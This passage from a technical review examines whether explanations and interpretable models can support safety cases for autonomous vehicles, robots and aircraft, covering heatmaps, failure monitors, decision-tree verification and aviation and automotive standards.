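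Explanation methods can disagree about the same model. *XMutant* (2025) cites a comparison by Zohdinasab and colleagues in which methods that explain single outputs and methods that explain the model as a whole gave dissimilar explanations for the same inputs. The two kinds of method explain somewhat different things, so both could be right, but a developer could choose whichever explanation looked better in the safety case.

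### Finding faults in driving networks

An explanation with these weaknesses can still help engineers find faults. The tool HUDD (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) starts with images that a network got wrong. It calculates how much each neuron contributed to the output for each image, then groups images with similar patterns. Engineers look for what the images in a group have in common, such as a driver's gaze close to the border between two categories. They can then estimate how often that situation will arise and how much harm it could cause, and HUDD selects similar images for retraining.

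Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error in the automotive networks they tested, and that retraining improved accuracy more than existing approaches did. This is useful evidence for a hazard analysis, and HUDD saves engineers from inspecting every failed image. However, HUDD needs enough errors to form a group. If Detector B's test images almost all contain pavement, there may be too few errors on images without it.

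Other systems use heatmaps to predict failures while the car is driving. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that predicts when a steering network's steering-wheel angle will be wrong by more than five degrees. The second network gave better warnings when it received saliency maps than when it received camera images. A later monitor, ThirdEye, converts attention maps into a score and raises an alarm when the score is unusual.

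*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ThirdEye with a method that uses no explanations. This method trains several copies of the steering network from different random starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a warning. In more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, it and a related method detected 6% to 15% more failures than ThirdEye and another earlier monitor, often several seconds in advance. The method that uses several copies caught most failures without any false alarms.

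Nobody reads the heatmaps in a monitor like ThirdEye. Engineers can justify the monitor by its measured detection and false-alarm rates, so the safety case does not depend on whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model. Judged by those rates, disagreement between networks gave better warning than the heatmaps did.

#### Planted cues

It matters more to an assessor whether an explanation can reveal a cue that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images so that the networks verifiably relied on them, then tested several kinds of explanation without assuming that the user knew what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue had no distinct location to highlight, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes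 indicated that a network depended on an artefact when it did not.

The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one success, in which engineers used heatmaps to spot spurious predictions by a network that locates chargers for electric buses. They then altered the training images to make the network more robust. A charger has a definite place in the image, so a highlight somewhere else is easy to notice. The same review, however, calls attention-based explanations unreliable.

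An attention map that omits something important is hard to interpret. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) presents a driving network designed to produce sparse, readable attention maps, and includes cases in which the maps missed the cause of a manoeuvre. The network may never have learned the relevant habit, such as looking both ways before turning right, or it may have learned the habit without the map showing it. Only the first would be a fault in the driving, but the map cannot show which explanation is correct.

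### What readers do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help people notice errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed written cases, some with advice from a model, and some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest x-ray. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients.

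| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the x-ray, yet showing them recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the bad advice, a gain that could be due to chance. The clinicians had little practice with such heatmaps, and training might improve the result. Still, a safety case should not rely on doctors to reject a bad prediction because its explanation looks wrong.

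Making a model transparent does not guarantee better supervision either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Compared with people who saw a small model as a black box, those who could see how it worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were members of the public judging single predictions. An assessor has weeks to study a model and can test it, so explanations may well be more useful in assessment than in operation.

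### Driving models that state their reasons

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into movements. Some recent ones for driving write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they choose a path. The reason is much easier to read than a heatmap, but it may not describe what determined the path.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons four models gave affected the paths they chose. They edited each reason, gave it back to the model and had the model choose a path again. They also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit. For scale, they compared each change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

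| Model | Reason deleted | Reason replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Unedited path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (on different scenes) | 7% | 8% | −1% | Too few scenes |

The percentages here come from the published distances. AutoVLA's stated direction was usually right, but deleting the reason changed its path more than rewriting the decision did. The stated direction and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Its reasons may therefore describe its path fairly well without causing it.

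Alpamayo-1.5 has nearly the opposite problem. Rewriting its stated decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 m on average, so the text has some effect. But when the stated decision was to move left or right, the path ended on that side less than half the time. The measure may explain part of this mismatch, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right on a right-hand bend.

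Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as the reason for its path and ran the model again. The new reason never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new reason.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no change in Alpamayo-1.5's path when they replaced its reason with contradictory ones. They tried this on only one scene, so the measurable effect that Manalu and colleagues found over hundreds of scenes is better evidence. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with the size of the errors in the models' paths (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

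#### Training for consistency

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. They trained a critic to check five links, including whether the model's description matches the scene and whether the path carries out the stated decision. They then rewarded a driving model both for passing these checks and for producing accurate paths.

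On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained only for accurate paths. The average path error rose from 4.17 m to 4.32 m. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model could choose its path by other means and still produce a matching explanation. Rewarding consistency in training could even make an unfaithful explanation harder to detect, since it removes the contradictions that would have revealed it.

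They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both its words and its path in 7.6% of them, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. The images were artificial, and another AI model judged the responses, but both results are far too low for a safety case to rely on. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which a driving model's stated reason changed in only 48% of the cases where disturbed images had moved its path a long way.

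### Reading a robot model's internal activity

Researchers can look for the causes of an action in the network's activity instead of its words. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each snapshot of activity, x, from a large dictionary of patterns, uᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣαᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most of the strengths αᵢ at zero. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a feature, will then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as "the gripper is about to close".

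Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, name a feature only if the name is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and they recheck this on new attempts at a task. They then force some features to stay on and watch the robot. In the robot model OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before.

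In another model, π0.5, a feature named for movement in one direction reliably accompanied that movement, but forcing the feature on reduced the movement from 36% of steps to 6%. An engineer who relied on the name alone would have predicted the opposite effect.

The named features detected failures well in simulation. For π0.5, a monitor that used them caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activity, without names, caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a physical robot, neither type of monitor was clearly better than chance in its main version, partly because operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures in one task, with one false alarm.

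The explanations were much weaker than the alarms. A language model that diagnosed failures from the active features named the right type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule did. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited set of concepts they had defined.

#### A mechanism behind brittle behaviour

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) investigated why robot models often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was processing a different scene. π0.5 repeated the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, but two other models did so only a little over half the time. On a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went back to the old position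 and either closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores a movement towards fixed coordinates, not a plan to reach an object. This fits the brittleness that earlier tests found and suggests what to test next. But they replaced activity close to the model's output, where the activity might encode little besides the movement, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the model chooses a movement in normal operation.

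They also found that an apparently accurate description of the activity can omit information the robot needs to perform its task. When they averaged π0.5's activity over 50 positions before applying the autoencoder, the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation. Yet when they ran the robot on the reconstructed activity, its success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that features will separate neatly into meaningful concepts, and selects features by their connection to observable events in the robot's behaviour.

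### Safety claims that explanations can support

Explanations are most useful when engineers can confirm them by other means. If a heatmap suggests that a detector relies on pavement, engineers can remove the pavement from the images and count how many objects the detector misses. That count goes into the safety case and remains valid even if the heatmap was wrong about everything else. Similarly, a group of similar errors can support a claim about their cause once new images with the suspected cause produce the same error.

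A claim that a network relies on no irrelevant cue is much harder to support. Heatmaps that appear to show no such cue are weak evidence, because the methods can miss cues and the reader may not recognise the ones they show. A driving model's stated reason is also not enough to show why a car braked, although investigators could use it as a lead. If a safety case includes the claim that an operator will catch errors with the help of explanations, it needs a trial in which such operators encounter errors.

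Monitors that use a model's internal activity can support claims about detection under the conditions in which engineers measured their performance. But the model in the earlier guard example takes one dangerous action in 1,000 hours. Even with a monitor that caught 99% of these actions in time, it would cause harm 100 times more often than Bloomfield and Rushby's rough figure for driverless cars. The monitor for π0.5 would catch less than 99% in time, because it typically raised the alarm ten steps after the failure had begun.

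## Whether interpretable models perform well enough to replace opaque ones

Engineers could avoid unfaithful explanations by using interpretable models. If these models performed as well as opaque ones, the dispute would be mostly settled. They often do on simple control tasks, where a few physical quantities describe the whole situation. Working from camera images is much harder, and the supposedly interpretable systems that steer from them still need an opaque network to process the images.

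### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right. Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

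1. The network controls the system while a program records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree takes control. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, and the program records what the network would have done in each.
4. The algorithm fits a new tree to all the records so far, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
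5. The engineers keep the tree that performs best in tests.

VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly:

weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action

Suppose a cart has to balance a pole. While the pole is upright, moving left might be worth 100 future points and moving right 98, so the weight is the difference, 2. Once the pole is tipping over, the values might be 95 and 5, so the weight is 90. The algorithm then trains on the second situation 45 times as often as the first. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

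| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Trees are convenient to verify because they divide situations into regions and take one action in each. If the physics is simple, engineers can write the whole system as a set of linear inequalities and use a solver to look for a starting point that leads to failure. In simplified Pong, the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. The original network did not fail there, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and added one question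 at the top of the tree. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

Their proof for cart-pole is much weaker because it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked later steps. They trained new trees, some with VIPER, and chose six tree-based controllers that scored at least 490 out of 500. All six passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and the proof for one stopped at step 27.

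Some of these failed proofs may be false alarms, because the method slightly overestimates where the cart can go. But two of the VIPER trees did fail in simulation. One was ten levels deep and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting points, so 1,000 test runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of revealing the problem. The other was three levels deep, so it had at most eight possible outcomes. A person could read such a tree in a minute, but to find the fault they would still have to work out how the cart and pole move over 200 steps.

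König and colleagues then used the failed proofs to retrain their trees, starting half of the practice runs from situations that had led to failure. For a car that must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably succeeds from every starting point. For cart-pole, the average proof grew from 64 steps to at least 93, but most attempts ran out of memory, none reached 200, and the average score fell from 496 to 423. Both problems are very small compared with driving, since two numbers describe the state of the car and four describe the cart and pole.

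### Where trees fall behind

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points at which a tree gives its answer. These are five of their ten tasks:

| Task | Network's average score | Tree's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
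| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic's trees did about as well as the networks on the simple tasks and beat the network at landing, perhaps because that network had overfitted. On the two harder tasks, running and walking, the trees scored about half as much as the networks. VIPER's tree nearly matched its network on half-cheetah, but it had almost five times as many leaves as Ringer and Tokic allowed, and VIPER's network scored less than half as much as theirs.

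Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They extracted about 40,000 simple controllers from expert networks, including trees, weighted sums and very small networks. These controllers almost always matched the experts on classic control tasks, but on average they did not match them on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the situation. No type of controller was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of simplicity and score in Pong, and a small network did so for the lunar lander.

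There may be better trees than those found so far. *SPOT* (2025) explains that the number of possible trees grows too fast with depth for programs to search them all, and that the usual shortcuts can give arbitrarily poor results. The scores therefore measure what current methods achieve, which is what matters to an engineer choosing a model today.

### Verifiable trees that nobody can read

A decision tree can be hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of following one decision from the difficulty of reading the whole model. A full tree with 12 levels contains 4,095 comparisons, but each decision uses only 12. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and four outputs has only 76 parameters, so it is much shorter to read, but every decision uses all 76, and few of them mean anything alone. Kohler and colleagues used running time and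 program length to estimate these two kinds of difficulty, and did not test human readers.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show that a program can verify properties of a model that people can't read. They extracted decision trees from networks that control a group of simulated drones. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 questions at one depth setting and 4,200 at another. Farooq and Iqbal call the trees interpretable, but nobody could hold that many questions in mind. A verification program still found that 16 of 18 required properties held, and it calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision, below the limit of 1%.

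That result applies to the trees, which agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Over a run of 200 steps, a drone's tree and network would disagree about four times. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks and got results within 0.6 percentage points. If engineers deploy the networks, this simulation is their main evidence and the proof is only supporting evidence. They could avoid this mismatch by deploying the trees, which are the models the proof covers.

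Engineers can make some decision trees readable by making them smaller. Ringer and Tokic reduced a lunar-lander tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell only from 237 to 206, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task. But scores for individual landings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 91, and engineers have to account for the poor landings in a safety case.

Trees were much easier to verify than networks in 2018. Bastani and colleagues needed under three seconds to measure how robust their Pong tree was at each of five points. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four of the points and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verification tools have improved greatly since then and can now settle every standard check on the unreadable ACAS Xu networks. Trees and ACAS Xu networks both take a few physical quantities as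 inputs, which helps assurance more than readability does because engineers can write down what the controller must do.

### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Another approach is to keep the neural network but make the part that controls the car very small. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping system loosely modelled on a worm's nervous system. A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 numbers, and 19 neurons with 253 connections turn these into a steering command. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) lists the 19 as 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron.

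IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement from one of the institutes that developed the system, reports that the system has 75,000 parameters. The 19 neurons and their connections, with four parameters per connection, account for only about 1,000. Nearly all the rest belong to the vision network, which remains opaque. An assessor could trace exactly how one of the 32 numbers affects the steering without knowing what in the image produced it.

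The developers tested the system on a real car and say that they could identify the role of every neuron in any driving decision. They also say that the network attends to the kerb and the horizon, but their evidence for this is saliency maps. The system's clearer advantage was robustness. A larger recurrent network, which retains information from earlier images, predicted human steering better on recorded data but drove badly when the researchers added noise to the images.

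In the 2026 successor, *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu kept the same division and tested several types of neuron in 19-neuron controllers behind a convolutional network. In this test, their preferred version was at least as accurate as a standard recurrent network of the same size, with a steering error of 0.142 compared with 0.145. The type of neuron used in 2020 had an error of 0.181.

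Their evidence for interpretability is weaker. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the steering output, and found an average correlation of 0.77 in winter, compared with 0.43 for the standard network. But a neuron that copied the steering command would score 1 without showing why the car turned. Farsang and Grosu also found that adding neurons made the networks less interpretable, so the approach may not extend to harder tasks. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) warns that even a small network can spread one behaviour over many neurons.

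Other researchers now use related "liquid" networks mainly for how they handle time. In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to steer a drone around obstacles when its control updates arrived irregularly. All 20 indoor test flights succeeded, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of such flights would fail. Huang, Chen and colleagues do not claim that people can audit the network. *LiquidMPPI* (2026) likewise evaluates liquid networks by how well they predict a drone's motion and help it follow a path.

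### Perception that reports named concepts

A concept-based model adds a step that people can check between the image and the answer. One part of the model scores named concepts, such as "head", "torso" and "legs", and a simpler part calculates the answer from those scores. Suppose a pedestrian detector used this rule:

pedestrian score = 0.3 × head + 0.5 × torso + 0.2 × legs

It reports a pedestrian if the result is at least 0.6. The figures are invented.

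| Person in the image | Head | Torso | Legs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in plain view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90, detected |
| In a wheelchair, with a blanket over the legs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52, missed |
| Standing, in a dark coat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50, missed |

An assessor could predict from the rule that the detector might miss the person in the wheelchair, because the rule raises the score when legs are visible. For the person in the dark coat, the low torso score is clearly wrong, but the rule doesn't explain why the first part of the model produced it. That part is still an opaque network, and its torso score could depend on pavement, as Detector B does. The model is easier to test because engineers can measure errors in each concept separately, but they need images with every concept labelled.

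Many interpretable controllers avoid this problem by taking a description of the scene as input. VIPER's Pong tree receives the position and speed of the ball, and Kohler and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that supply the positions of objects. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent systems often assume a deep-learning program will extract the objects from the image. Bastani and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that verification needs a physical model of the scene anyway. The simplification is reasonable for verifying the controller, but because of it, these successes provide little evidence about whether an interpretable model could find a pedestrian in a camera image.

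### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular driving system divides the task into stages, such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. An end-to-end system learns to produce a path directly from images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes in pixels and produces a trajectory, with "no distinct internal modules connected by human-designed interfaces".

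A modular system can be easier to assure even if every module is opaque. If the car drives towards a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects, to help determine whether the fault is in perception or planning. They can also turn measured errors into safety margins. The car in the earlier braking example needs 26.25 m to stop. If its perception can overstate distances by up to 10%, the guard should start braking when the reported distance is about 28.9 m. This works only if the guard uses the reported distance. An end-to-end network may produce a list of objects as a side output that has no effect on the path the network chooses.

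Dividing the task also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues point out that modular systems for drones accumulate delays and pass errors from one stage to the next, which makes them slower to react among dense obstacles. The interface between stages can also discard useful information. For example, a planner that receives only a pedestrian's position cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone.

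Driving benchmarks are not good evidence for either design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that comparisons of architectures often turn into "comparisons of hidden evaluation machinery". It also cites tests in which strong models did much worse when conditions changed, a weakness their average scores had hidden. A fair comparison would give both designs the same sensors, training data and roads. Waymo's crash record doesn't show which design is better either, because it measures the whole system rather than the contribution of its internal design.

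Companies also have a commercial interest in the designs they develop. NVIDIA's engineers wrote the account of PilotNet, and the company sells computers for self-driving cars. A competition for end-to-end driving systems also carries NVIDIA's name, but the results cannot show how a fully modular system would have performed.

One entry in that competition combined elements of both designs. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and came third, ahead of most entries built on large general-purpose models. Their network estimates the position of the vehicle ahead, and ordinary rules use this estimate to control speed. They report that safe following depends on this combination. An assessor could read the speed rules and measure the errors in the estimate without understanding the vision network.

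### Testing what experts believe

*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026), a field study of small models in industry, shows what a readable model can add when its inputs are sensor readings. The study concerns a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. A guide pushes the cable down into a trench. If the force gets too high, the guide retracts to protect the cable, which may then lie too shallow and need a second pass. The model warns operators of sudden peaks in the load.

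Four experts gave seven beliefs about what causes these peaks. Each testable belief was then written as a feature that a program can calculate, such as the average change in speed between 60 and 36 seconds earlier. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, gave each feature a weight. A belief passed if its feature's weight had the expected sign consistently across cables.

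| What experts thought makes a peak more likely | Result at the first wind farm (42 cables) |
|---|---|
| The guide is moving deeper | Supported |
| The load has recently been unsteady | Supported, but less consistently |
| The vehicle is speeding up | No consistent effect |
| The soil is denser or stickier | Inconsistent |

The other three beliefs, about steering, boulders and the depth of the digging tools, could not be tested in that uniform, sandy seabed. Both supported effects appeared again at a second wind farm, which had 11 cables and harder soil.

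The result for speed shows how a readable model can still mislead. Scaramuzza and Tamburri point out that crews tend to speed up when conditions are good, which could hide a danger. The model's weight for speed correctly describes the pattern in the data but does not prove that speeding up is safe.

The model predicted peaks up to three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.84 and fits in 32 kilobytes of memory. Scaramuzza and Tamburri did not train an opaque model for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the readable one is less accurate. They accept that a more complex model might fit better. They also estimate that following the model's advice would cut unproductive time by 11%, but they based this on replaying old recordings, not on a live trial.

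Adding the experts' knowledge roughly halved the false alarms. The model without that knowledge was otherwise identical, so the improvement came from better features rather than the model's simplicity, and an opaque network could use the same features. The readable weights did help engineers catch an error at the second wind farm, where the model linked very dense soil to a lower chance of peaks. The engineers looked at the cable behind this result, found that the correlation was spurious, and kept a potentially dangerous rule from reaching the operators.

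## What standards and regulators require

A company whose only well-performing model is opaque needs to know whether a regulator will accept it. Laws and regulations bind every product they cover, while standards and official guidance are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator's decision about a particular product requires them. As of late 2026, most official texts that call for explanation are voluntary.

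### Aircraft in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring explanations. In April 2022, after applicants proposed aircraft systems containing neural networks, it issued a special condition. A special condition is an extra requirement for projects with features that existing rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) explains that the agency's rules for small aeroplanes lacked adequate specifications for explainability. The applicant "is requested to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective" in EASA's concept paper on machine learning. The concept paper is only guidance, but its objectives bind an applicant once EASA makes the special condition part of the project.

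Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who all work for companies that build aircraft or their equipment, describe what the objectives involve in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. One group concerns learning assurance, which means finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Engineers document where the data came from and check its quality. They test the model on independent data, put numerical bounds on how well it generalises, and show that it still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

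Another group covers explainability and requires that people receive "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how the application produces its results. Engineers and certifiers need enough technical detail to justify the model's behaviour, and pilots or air traffic controllers need enough to interpret its output. Possible methods include interpretable models, heatmaps and rules extracted from a network.

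EASA also allows for models whose internal logic may not be fully explainable, but it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. An applicant therefore has to address explainability but does not have to explain the model fully. Some heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are random, so an applicant may be able to meet the requirement with an explanation from which the certifier learns very little about the model.

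EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It said people need to understand the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A manufacturer could provide most of this information without showing how the network works inside.

These demands are not yet part of general aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. A second proposal will connect them to the existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work included only the first proposal. EASA is also still revising the concept paper. In June 2026, it published a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning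 and advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation.

### Aircraft in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) starts from the same difficulty but does not ask for explanations. It notes that conventional methods assume "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the whole aircraft. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that do not change in service. Those regulations require a designer to show that the system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable.

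The roadmap mentions AI explainability only as a research topic. It also refers to a future industry standard for validating some models as black boxes. Like EASA's concept paper, the roadmap is not a regulation. The FAA planned position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars.

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has already set one precedent with a small neural network it built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose this function for a trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a failure has only a minor effect. Collins described to the FAA the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and training process, along with test results showing that it met its requirements. The two then agreed on a method of showing compliance, and the FAA approved that method. Bezzecchi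 and colleagues do not mention any explanation of individual outputs or of the network's internal activity.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has set out six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements for a model:

- precision, meaning how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
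- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

Engineers can assess all six from the data and from the model's inputs and outputs.

### Which criticality levels are within reach

Aviation engineers assign each component a design assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). The Collins network is at level D. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as reading runway signs. On an airliner, regulators expect major failures less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, engineers could show that rate with 95% confidence after 300,000 failure-free hours, which is a long test but feasible if the hours are spread across many systems.

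The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have set the same upper limit in their joint draft standard for machine learning in aviation. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, restricts the first edition to level C and to models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. The committee acknowledges that people cannot directly understand a complex learned model. It relies instead on a controlled development process and measured performance, taking the view that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Human factors are outside the standard's scope, so it does not cover what pilots need explained to them.

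The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December. The FAA has objected to the draft's emphasis on the development process because the agency would rather evaluate the finished model.

EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for them. In 2024, the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

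In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE (2026) tried to write a safety argument for level A. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras on the nose and wings each feed a separate neural network, and the flight-management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

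The argument covers intent, correctness and innocuity, the same three properties that Bloomfield and Rushby use, and does not explain the networks. Paul and colleagues leave the question of adding some explainability to later work. They also do not know how to assign a failure probability to each network, which is a more serious gap. If all three networks made the same mistake, their outputs would still agree and the system would raise no alarm.

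| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind applicants? | Explanation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition | Final since April 2022 | Yes, on projects where EASA applies it | To an appropriate level, with extra safety measures where full insight is not possible |
| EASA concept paper | Second issue published, third in draft | Only through a special condition | The source of the objectives above |
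| EASA specifications | Proposed | Not yet | Included among the proposed topics |
| FAA roadmap | First version, July 2024 | No | A research topic |
| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | No | Emphasis on process and performance |

### Road vehicles

Carmakers work with several voluntary standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera and detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers search for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Priyadershi and colleagues report that one of its annexes treats explainability as a safety-related property. The standard's main text requires engineers to identify errors, faults and weaknesses in the AI as part of a safety analysis.

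UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case has to address but lets developers choose the argument and evidence. They could use explanations of the model, but they could also rely on guards, tests and operating data.

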